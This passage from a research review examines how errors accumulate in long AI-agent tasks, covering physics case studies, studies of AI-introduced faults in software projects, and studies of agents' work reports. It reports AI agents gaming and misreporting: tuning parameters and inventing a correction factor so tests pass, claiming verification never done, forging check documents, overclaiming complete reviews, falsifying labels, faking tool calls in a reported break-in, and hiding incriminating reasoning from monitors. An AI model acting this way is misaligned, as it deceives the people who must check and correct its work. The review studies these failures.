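According to the formula, the chance of a perfect run falls exponentially, but at a constant error rate the expected number of errors grows linearly. It grows exponentially only if existing errors cause new ones faster than anyone removes them.

The stock model from the first section makes this precise. If each existing error causes an average of g new ones per step, and a full review after the step removes a net share r of all errors, the old stock is multiplied each time by

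(1 + g)(1 − r).

The number of errors grows exponentially if this product is above 1 and levels off if it is below 1. In the earlier example with g = 0.05, the 66 errors after 20 unreviewed steps become 242 after 40. A review that removes only 10% of the errors after each step would hold the number at about 33. But r is an average, and it is zero for an error that no reviewer recognises, so that error can go on causing others however many other errors the reviews remove.

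Whether agents correct themselves seems to depend on the feedback they get. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents don't notice their mistakes but recover because feedback from the environment reveals them, while agents that operate a computer notice their errors but stay stuck without such feedback. Planning also affects recovery. In the simulations in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that compared whole courses of action before moving could recover no matter when the first error occurred.

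LeCun's argument also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Self-conditioning violates this assumption and makes long runs worse, but when errors cluster in some runs, more runs finish without any. For example, if half the runs have an error rate of 0.2% per step and the other half 1.8%, the average is 1%, but 49% of runs get through 100 steps without an error, compared with 37% if every run had a 1% rate.

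The exponential curve still often fits. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three curves on 10,664 runs. Geometric decay, which has the same shape as LeCun's formula, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly at some critical length, and strong models were nearly perfect up to that point.

Even where the formula holds, it doesn't determine how large e is. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single reply and get the total right at least 80% of the time. If it corrected none of its slips, it made about one error in 10,000 additions. The error rate can keep falling, so "doomed" is too strong a word.

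### What success rates can show about recovery

In 2025, Ord found that a constant failure rate fit agents' performance well. One would expect such a rate if any single failure ruined the task, so Ord took the fit as a sign that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, though he called the results only suggestive.

The data came from the research organisation METR, whose figures already did not quite fit a constant failure rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the task length at which a model succeeds half the time was 4 to 6 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. A constant failure rate implies a factor of ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1. The measured factor depends partly on the type of curve METR chose, but it suggests the falling failure rate that led Ord to drop his hypothesis.

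Hamilton fitted curves of the form S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where S is the chance of success at a task of length t and s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is less than 1. He found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. One possible, though unproven, explanation is that people recover from mistakes best and that models have learned to do so a little.

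*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks bends the curve in the same way, so that conclusion doesn't follow. In the mixed runs above, 49% get through the first 100 steps without an error and 71% of those get through the next 100, although no single run has become more reliable. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Testing for it requires running the same task repeatedly.

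Transcripts provide more direct evidence. METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and a later model, and found that the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. But the errors that remain may be worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at correcting without outside information. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the worst errors in two documented physics projects well.

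### Schwartz's wrong formula

Schwartz's paper is about the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The standard approximations fail at one point in its distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was meant to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem that suited a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself.

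Claude's first pass through the seven stages took about two and a half hours. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. By 22 December, the draft looked professional and its plots matched expectations, but Schwartz had not yet read it carefully.

Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the reasons they didn't. It had also claimed to have checked things it hadn't. Such adjustments can easily hide an error, because a curve in the wrong place may be the only visible sign that a formula is wrong. After a couple more days of corrections, Schwartz asked Claude to look again, and it found nothing further even though the worst error was still there.

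The early mistake was a factorization formula that Claude had borrowed from another physical system. Such a formula splits a prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. One part describes particles that fly off in nearly the same direction (the collinear part), and another describes low-energy radiation. Schwartz's routine check compared the draft with Claude's notes, so it couldn't catch a mistake that was in both. The later results couldn't expose the error either, because Claude had calculated them from the formula.

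In several smaller errors, Claude again used something familiar where it didn't apply. It kept going back to textbook conventions after Schwartz had told it to use others. In one piece of code, it simplified a formula from the paper to resemble other examples. It also asserted that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy, but found a quadratic relationship when Schwartz made it start over.

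Schwartz spent hours diagnosing the error, and his diagnosis got the project moving again. His prompt told Claude that the collinear part was wrong and that it had to derive a new "jet function". Claude could have done this derivation earlier, but it had not recognized that the version it was using might be wrong.

Schwartz then took Claude through the field's standard checks, such as whether the result has the right form in limits where the answer is known. Each check exposed more bugs. Claude hadn't known which checks to run, but once Schwartz named one, Claude took only about five minutes to do it. Getting the results right took about a week, with some help from other models checking the calculations.

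### Nguyen's 33 sessions in the wrong design

In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes a project with much stronger automatic checks. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, he supervised Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as it wrote CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of software that predict how galaxies cluster. An established program, CLASS-PT, does the same calculation, so the agent could test each function against known output. A shared log recorded what earlier sessions had tried. Nguyen also banned "fudge factors", numbers tuned only to make a test pass.

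He counted 15 problems that needed attention. The agent solved ten alone, most of them wrong conventions or badly transcribed formulas, and quickly solved two more with his help. The other three needed his judgment, and all three came from one early choice.

CLASS-PT contains two versions of the calculation. The agent found both and followed the simpler one, which assumes that the clustering signal is damped equally in every direction. That choice was reasonable for the configuration it was testing. But astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from the shift in its light, and the galaxy's own motion distorts that distance along the line of sight, so the damping depends on direction.

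After the first 24 sessions, the three results that don't include this distortion matched CLASS-PT to within 1%, while the six that do were wrong by 8 to 86%. The agent spent the next 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, and each change that improved one result made another worse. No set of coefficients could have worked, because the design couldn't represent damping that varies with direction.

The log kept the agent from trying the same thing twice, but the design was never questioned in any entry. Nguyen suggests that a person step in after 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement, which would have flagged the problem around session 30 instead of session 56.

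At one point he told the agent that its whole design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, but it reaffirmed the design and went back to working on the coefficients. Then he supplied the missing idea, that the damping depends on direction. The agent recognised that the other version in CLASS-PT was relevant and rebuilt the code in a single session. The errors fell to 1 or 2%, and four of the six results were soon within 1%.

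To fix the remaining two, the agent searched for a correction factor and found that 0.27 brought every result within 1%, and all the tests passed. But the number had no basis in the theory, and Nguyen expected it to give wrong predictions for any universe with properties different from the test universe's. The agent did not regard it as a fudge factor, because it had put the number inside an existing formula.

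The correction factor lasted 50 minutes. Nguyen gives two accounts of how he caught it. In one, he asked what 0.27 corresponded to in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it corresponded to nothing. In the other, setting the factor to zero made the errors reappear and exposed a structural fault. The fault was the original assumption, which survived in one part of the calculation that still used the damping from the simpler version. Changing three lines of code removed both the assumption and the need for a correction factor.

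### What a single self-reported case can show

Nguyen's project, though only one case, shows that a wrong assumption can survive an extensive test suite, a faithful log, an explicit request to reconsider, and even the redesign that was supposed to remove it. Both projects started making progress again when an expert gave the agent specific information about the physics. This fits the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, in which a note about an error clearly helped only when it included the right value, although the task there, filling in a grid, was much simpler.

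Neither case shows how often such errors occur or how often finding them requires an expert. Nguyen intervened only when the agent was stuck, so his record contains no examples of his intuition misleading the project. He also didn't test whether pointing the agent to the other version of the code, without explaining the physics, would have been enough. Schwartz chose a problem whose solution he could judge, and he published his account on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

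The records also have gaps. The transcripts of Nguyen's sessions had been deleted by the time he reviewed the sessions, and the development log doesn't show who proposed each fix, so he relied on memory and the agent's own review. Two attempts to classify who had solved each of the 15 problems matched on 12. The text and the table in his paper also differ on which two problems he helped solve faster.

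Nguyen concludes that his supervision, more than the model's ability, determined whether the software could be trusted. His account makes this plausible, but one project can't establish it. That would require comparing different models under the same supervision, and the same model under different kinds of supervision. Both accounts also include only the errors somebody eventually found, a limitation that better records wouldn't remove.

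## How long AI-introduced faults last in software projects

Nguyen had to reconstruct part of his project from memory. Most software projects have a better record, because version control stores every saved set of changes (a *commit*) with its date and author. Researchers can open any past version, check whether it contains a fault, and trace that fault through later versions to the present. Programs can detect some kinds of fault, so researchers can also count faults that nobody on the project has noticed.

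The largest study of this kind is *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). It covers about 302,600 commits made with AI assistants in 6,299 public repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history).

### From the commit to the latest version

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for commits with explicit marks of AI use, such as the account name of a coding bot, an Anthropic email address, or a line naming an AI tool as co-author. They limited the study to established projects with code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and to the five assistants with the most commits: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin.

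For each commit, they ran *static analysis* on the changed files from just before and just after it. Static analysis looks for known problem patterns in code without running it. They counted an issue as introduced if it was absent before the commit and lay on a line that the commit had changed. Without the second condition, an old issue that had moved down the file could look new. They then searched the latest version of each file for the same issue in similar surrounding code.

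The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were *code smells*, flaws that make code harder to maintain without breaking it, such as unused variables or error handlers that silently ignore every error. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, mostly references to variables that don't exist, and 4.7% were security issues. Across all five assistants, 9.1% of commits introduced at least one issue, and those commits averaged 17.5 issues each. The share ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though Liu and colleagues caution that people may use the tools for different work.

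AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. The counting rule favours removals a little, because an issue that disappeared from anywhere in the file counted as fixed, but a new issue counted only if it was on a changed line. AI commits did worse on the more serious types, introducing more correctness issues than they fixed and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

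### How many issues were still there

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. They break this figure down by age but not by type of issue, so it mostly reflects code smells, the most common type.

| Time since the issue entered | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
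| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

More than half of the issues were less than three months old. The survival rate hardly depends on age, even though people have had the least time to fix the newest issues. If issues disappeared at a constant rate and only 21.3% were left within three months, at most 1% (0.213^3) would be left after nine, but the measured figure is 22.8%. People seem to remove most issues early or not at all, much as repeated review passes in the stock model removed the easy errors and left the hard ones. But the age groups come from different projects and different generations of AI models, so the table doesn't follow one set of issues over time.

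Some cases fit this pattern. Claude added an unused variable to the PDF tool Stirling-PDF, and a maintainer removed it a day later because the project's checks flagged it. In a function of the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin passed on a variable that it had never defined. This error crashes the program only when someone uses that function, and it was fixed after 42 days. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, so the request can hang forever if the other server doesn't answer. It was still there in 2026.

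The overall rate of 22.7% may be too low for a typical commit. Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand to test their method, and the accuracy figures they report imply that 48 were still present. They drew this sample from commits they had already checked, so commits with hundreds of issues probably weighed less in it than in the full count. If a project removes all the issues from one such commit, the overall rate falls a lot even though most commits are unaffected.

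An issue counted as resolved even if it disappeared only because somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file. Liu and colleagues also scanned every branch of a project, including work not yet merged into the main version, so an issue that somebody caught before merging would count as resolved too. This may have happened in the archiving tool ArchiveBox, where an error handler that ignored all errors lasted only hours. The title of the commit that repaired it mentions comments from an AI review tool.

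Liu and colleagues report that the number of surviving issues grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. This growth reflects adoption of AI tools more than neglect of the issues. They checked survival only once, in the latest version, and counted the surviving issues cumulatively by the date each was introduced, so the total could not have fallen. Nearly half of all the commits were less than three months old.

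Static analysis also misses most of the errors described in the previous section. It would not have flagged Schwartz's factorization formula or Nguyen's correction factor of 0.27, because both were valid code that computed the wrong thing. About 14% of the issues it reported in the hand-checked sample were false alarms.

### Is human code any different?

A survival rate of 22.7% can't be attributed to AI without a comparable figure for human code. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out this comparison because developers often use AI without recording it, so a group of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI code.

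*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project reviews before merging them into its main version. The pull requests came from 215 projects that had merged both human and AI work. By the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge, somebody had changed or deleted 34.5% of the human lines, 38.0% of Devin's, and 24.1% of those from assistants that work under closer supervision, mainly Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Within the same project, an AI line was about 17% less likely than a human line to change at any given moment.

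These percentages give every pull request the same weight. When each line was given equal weight instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues show why with an invented project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody changes. In this project, 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have.

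They found that people changed about a quarter of all AI lines in five months or more, whereas over three quarters of the flagged issues in Liu and colleagues' study had disappeared, most of them within three months. Many projects run static analysis themselves, so a flagged line is much more likely to be repaired than an ordinary one. Errors that no tool flags may last about as long as the lines they are in.

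A line of code that lasts a long time may be correct, or it may contain an error that nobody has found. Studies that count repairs measure faults more directly, and their results are less favourable to AI. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri et al., 2026) looked for later pull requests that demonstrably fixed an earlier one. Of 4,505 merged AI pull requests, 4.5% received such a fix within 30 days. The odds were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came in the first week.

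Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that people changed or deleted AI lines at about the same overall rate as human lines, but changed AI lines to fix defects about 1.5 times as often. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated the analysis on their own data and found that the result for defect fixes changed with the method they used to sort commits by purpose.

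Their earlier study had the same problem. Its keyword search treated "auth", short for authentication, as a sign of security work, but it also matched "Co-authored-by", which AI tools add to their commits. The search classed 29.7% of AI code changes and 18.8% of human code changes as preventive. Matching whole words reduced both figures to below 4%.

The follow-up study ran 88 versions of the survival analysis. In almost every version, code from the supervised assistants lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 versions showed that people changed its code sooner than human code. After accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only 3 versions still showed this, which would not be unusual even if the authorship labels were shuffled.

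There is fairly good evidence that projects don't throw AI code away faster than human code, and there are some signs that AI code gets more repairs in its first weeks. The extra repairs could mean that it has more errors, or that people watch it more closely and find a larger share of its errors.

### A trial with later developers

Code without errors can still lead to errors later if the next developer can't understand it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, each solution went to a randomly chosen new developer, who had to extend it without AI.

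The later developers took about as long with AI-assisted code as with code written without AI, and the quality of what they produced did not differ significantly. Borg and colleagues measured quality with an automatic score that penalises more than 25 kinds of code smell. Any advantage from the AI-assisted code was at most small and very uncertain. The first developers who used AI had saved time, with a median reduction of 30.7%.

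The random assignment makes this the cleanest comparison in the section, but it covers only one handover. Each solution contained one new feature and passed to one new developer, so small problems had no chance to accumulate. The assignment was random only in the second phase, so the people who wrote the original solutions with AI may have differed from those who wrote them without it. The experiment also took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines and answered questions, before the arrival of agents that edit many files on their own.

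### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects for months. It compared the development of 806 open-source projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor with that of 1,380 similar projects that had no Cursor settings file. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of that file.

In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% on average, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both stayed higher.

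Most of this came from the projects' growth, since more code produces more warnings. Once He and colleagues accounted for codebase size, Cursor had no measurable effect on warnings. The adopters' code was still about 9% more complex than that of comparable projects, which size couldn't explain.

He and colleagues also estimated that higher complexity and more warnings slow later work. This resembles the stock model in which errors cause further errors, except that here the existing problems take up time. The effect is too small to explain the lost speed by itself, since they estimate that complexity would have had to rise by roughly 300% to cancel Cursor's benefit. They think many developers probably became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects remained faster in months when people were still changing the Cursor settings.

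### Twice as many pull requests

A company can keep its developers using AI for longer than a volunteer project can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technical director told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attributed only part of this increase to AI. They compared developers with themselves before they adopted the tools, and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5.

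Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which they left written comments fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI tools reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

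The available measures of quality changed little under these conditions. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say such measures miss defects and poor maintainability.

Both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it keeps the merge rate high, and nobody reverts a change whose fault they haven't found. He and colleagues also found that developers did not open more bug fixes than new features in the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-written code. But two weeks is too short to count faults like the undefined variable in Firecrawl, and in the projects that Rahman and colleagues followed, half of the changes to merged lines came more than about 40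 days after the merge.

At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The company's data don't show whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI code.

### Do these results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing rates with totals. Suppose that 2% of a company's pull requests contain a fault that gets past review. At 1,000 pull requests a month, 20 new faults enter the code. At 3,100 a month, 62 do, although the rate is the same. If the company keeps finding and repairing 20 a month, the number of undetected faults, which had been stable, grows by 42 a month.

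This also reconciles most of the Cursor study's findings with the trial by Borg and colleagues. Everyone in the trial built the same feature, so AI could not increase the amount of code much. The open-source projects in the Cursor study had no such limit, and most of their additional warnings came with the additional code.

The studies still disagree on two points. The extra 9% of complexity in the Cursor projects did not appear in the trial, perhaps because the tools had changed or because the trial's single feature left little room for complexity. And in the open-source projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, AI pull requests needed more fixes than human ones, but the company's revert rate did not rise. Reverts are a cruder measure, since developers often repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it. Tracing each of the company's fixes to the change that made it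 necessary might settle the matter, but He and colleagues lacked the file-level data to do this.

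## What the AI reports about its own work

Nobody can check everything in a long project, so people decide what to check partly from what the AI reports it has done. A false report can therefore lead them to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

In the worked example from the first section, a person who reviews each new step ends up with 22 errors after 20 steps. Suppose the AI reports that it has verified half of the steps, and the person skips those. If the AI checked them as well as the person would have, the total is still 22, and the person reads half as much. If the AI didn't check them, each skipped step leaves 2 errors instead of 1.1, and the total is 31.

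An AI can report that it has finished a task, that it has verified a result, that something is uncertain, or that it has found a mistake in its earlier work. False reports of completion or verification do harm because they give people a reason to move on. When the AI fails to report uncertainty or an earlier mistake, the harm is that people lose a reason to look again.

### Claude's reports to Schwartz

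Schwartz's physics project had trouble with all four. Claude wrote "verified" without checking. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to the correct simpler forms, it produced "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. Claude later said that one of these documents assumed the coefficients satisfied the condition it was supposed to test, so the test could not have failed.

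The reported uncertainty was wrong too. Schwartz had asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three standard sources of error. Claude decided one was too large and left it out, then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. The result is arguably worse than a plot with no band, because readers will assume from the narrow band that somebody has worked out how far to trust the curve.

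Claude admitted mistakes once Schwartz pointed to them. After he questioned one suspicious term, it replied that it had only been masking the problem. But he also found that if he pressed it to think hard about something, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, even if that answer wasn't justified. If a model does this, neither its retractions nor its reassurances are good evidence of whether the work is right. Asking for the calculation at least gives the user something to check.

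Schwartz wrote standing instructions that told Claude not to skip steps with phrases such as "this becomes", and to show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. He thought such instructions helped a little, but not enough. This is one user's experience with a 2025 model, so it can't show how common false reports are.

### Reports in ordinary programming work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They compared the claims in each report with the log of what the agent had done up to that point, and called a claim unfaithful if the log contradicted it or did not fully support it.

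The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%) and three or more in 57. Their accuracy figures for a detection program imply that roughly one in five claims was unfaithful. The sessions came from developers who chose to log their work on public projects, so the rate in companies may differ.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% of them overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done real work too. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another agent ran a code checker and reported "All clean", but it had kept only the line of output showing that 236 files had been checked, which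 appears whether or not the checker finds errors.

After a challenge, the typical case took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time. A few cases took much longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These figures leave out the false claims that nobody challenged, which may take more effort to deal with later.

Asking the agent to check again doesn't always help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a case in which a developer asked for an item-by-item check that a feature was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten items were in place. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

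### Claims to have read everything

Checking whether an agent opened a file is easier than checking whether its work is correct. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark, OverclaimBench, on this difference. Twelve models reviewed collections of files in five tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each collection was small enough for every model to read in full, and each agent was asked to report how it had scoped its review.

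A program then searched the log for text from each file. A file counted as read if a single line of it appeared, so an agent that had only skimmed still passed. If the agent had missed any files, an AI judge compared the agent's report with the list of those files. The table shows the results for five of the models and for all twelve combined.

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
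|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Only about a fifth of the incomplete reviews disclosed that they were incomplete. The ranking of the models depends on whether silence counts against a model. Grok 4.6 made the fewest false claims of a complete review, but in more than half of its runs it didn't say whether its review was complete. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted that its review was incomplete or falsely claimed to have read everything.

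Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, partly because admissions were more common in a task with especially difficult defects. An honest report therefore doesn't indicate a better review, but it does give the user a reason to keep looking.

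In a further experiment, some agents had to share the work with subagents, other AI agents that each handle part of the job. These agents read more files, but when a review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports, depending on the model, didn't disclose that. When an agent uses subagents, its final report is based partly on what they report to it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

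These rates are too high to apply to AI work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. The 37% that Yang and colleagues found is a better guide to everyday programming, although it also includes fairly harmless claims such as a miscounted list.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), AI systems built or improved other agents and then reported on the result. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one unsupported report, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of its final program, although it had never run that version.

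### What developers expect and measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, treats a model's false reports about its own work as a safety problem for two reasons. Such reports make it harder for people to supervise the model, and a model that makes them may also be willing to put finishing a task ahead of other safety considerations.

One of OpenAI's tests uses coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading statements, such as false reports of actions, checks or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol produced such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model needs a search tool that isn't available, and its final message should disclose this. GPT-5.6 Sol left out this disclosure ten times as often as Astra.

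OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products, so the ratios between the models' rates are more useful than the rates themselves. The ratios suggest progress, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself.

There is less evidence about whether models report their own earlier mistakes. In every case that Yang and colleagues collected, a user had challenged the agent's claim, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often agents report mistakes unprompted. Apollo Research tested Astra on a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

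Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rate substantial evidence of how the model generally behaves. Apollo's testing period was short, and Astra recognized in its written reasoning that it was being tested in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

### A complete plan with an unsupported claim

A model can review its plan carefully and still report work it has no evidence of having done. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) demonstrates this with a small invented case about approving a new supplier. The model Phi-4 wrote a plan and reviewed it against a general checklist. After this review, the plan listed all six required tasks correctly.

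The model then reported all six tasks as complete, but the report for one of them lacked the required evidence. In the control version, the system accepted the model's claims and closed the case in all three runs. In the other version, a separate program called MATRIX compared each claim with the evidence its task required and kept the case open in all three runs.

The experiment shows that reviewing a plan and verifying its execution are separate jobs. The self-review established that nothing was missing from the list, which is not evidence that anyone did the work. The result of 3 out of 3 is not an error rate, because Salas designed the control to accept the model's claims, wrote the case himself, and ran it three times at a setting that makes the model's output vary as little as possible.

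### Deception or a claim with no check behind it

Schwartz wrote that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". The documents he found show that the results were unjustified, but they can't show what Claude hoped. A model that has learned from many finished reports might write "verified" simply because such reports usually end with that word. Deliberate deception would require the model to represent the claim as false and make it in order to mislead.

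OverclaimBench avoids the question by comparing only the report with the log. The model's context already contained everything needed to correct a false claim, but this doesn't prove that the model used that information when it wrote the report.

All nine of the unsupported reports in *AgentSWE* claimed that work was complete. If these were random slips, some would have described finished work as unfinished, so the pattern shows a bias toward success. Training could produce this bias without any plan to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may rate a convincing report higher than one that admits a gap. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been easy enough for models to do everything they reported, so training never separated finishing the work from claiming to have finished it.

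They tested neither explanation. OpenAI did attribute false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. However, the later GPT-5.6 models failed to disclose the gap in 94% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

Stronger evidence of intent comes from tests that change a model's reasons to be honest. When Apollo's instructions explained the harm that inaccurate labels would do, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. At its earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34 runs. The falsification therefore depended on the stakes, which doesn't look like a random slip, although a warning about harm might also make a careless model more careful.

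The clearest evidence for deliberate deception is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, whose investigation Smyth and colleagues cite, found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs. The agents expected a grader to inspect their logs, so the faked calls are hard to explain as stock phrases.

OpenAI uses models' written reasoning to flag misbehaviour, but that reasoning may not reveal a model's intent. OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. For most false reports in ordinary work, the available evidence can show that the claim was unsupported, but not why the model made it.

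This distinction affects which evidence a user can trust. If a model wrote "verified" without running a check, asking for the check's output will usually expose that. But a model that forges output can pass this test, so to catch forgery, the user needs a record that the model can't write to.

### What a useful report contains

Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success specify the version it applies to, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. An accurate report would have given the test result and added that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

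A correction should identify the claim it replaces, keep whatever was right, and state what remains to be done. In another session, an agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. Correcting the number in the conversation wasn't enough, because the wrong number was also in the project's status file. A vague retraction can also do harm by withdrawing good work along with the mistake. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding models only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

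A correction also needs to list the later results that depend on the corrected item. For Schwartz's factorization formula, that list would have included nearly everything in the paper. In another of Salas's experiments, a privacy rule changed after the model had completed six tasks, only one of which depended on the rule. In each of three runs, Salas's system used recorded dependencies and repeated only that task, while a control without them repeated all six. Both versions ended up to date, so the benefit was less repeated work. But Salas had supplied the dependencies and announced the change, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could have worked them out.

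Demanding evidence for everything can also lead to complete work being rejected. Salas tried an automatic completeness rule on 30 new sets of documents, which separate AI reviewers had also judged. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete sets but also all 7 complete ones, so it did no better than a rule that rejects everything.

Comparing a report with its log is easier to automate. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. A version that used their list of common patterns found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They caution that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, and they haven't yet tested whether better reports lead people to better decisions about what to check.

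## What human reviewers miss in AI work

A false report from the AI can persuade a person to skip a check, but errors often remain even when the person does check the work. To remove an error, a reviewer has to decide to look at the part that contains it, notice that something looks wrong, judge correctly that it is an error, and act on that judgment even though the AI's version is fluent and confident.

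The chances of getting through these steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer looks at 80% of the work, notices 70% of the errors there, judges 90% of those correctly and corrects 90% of the ones judged to be errors. The reviewer does fairly well at every step but removes only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 45% of the errors. Looking at all of the work with the same care would raise this to 57%. Few experiments measure the steps separately, but the step that seems to go wrong differs from one experiment to another.

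### Automation bias and planted errors

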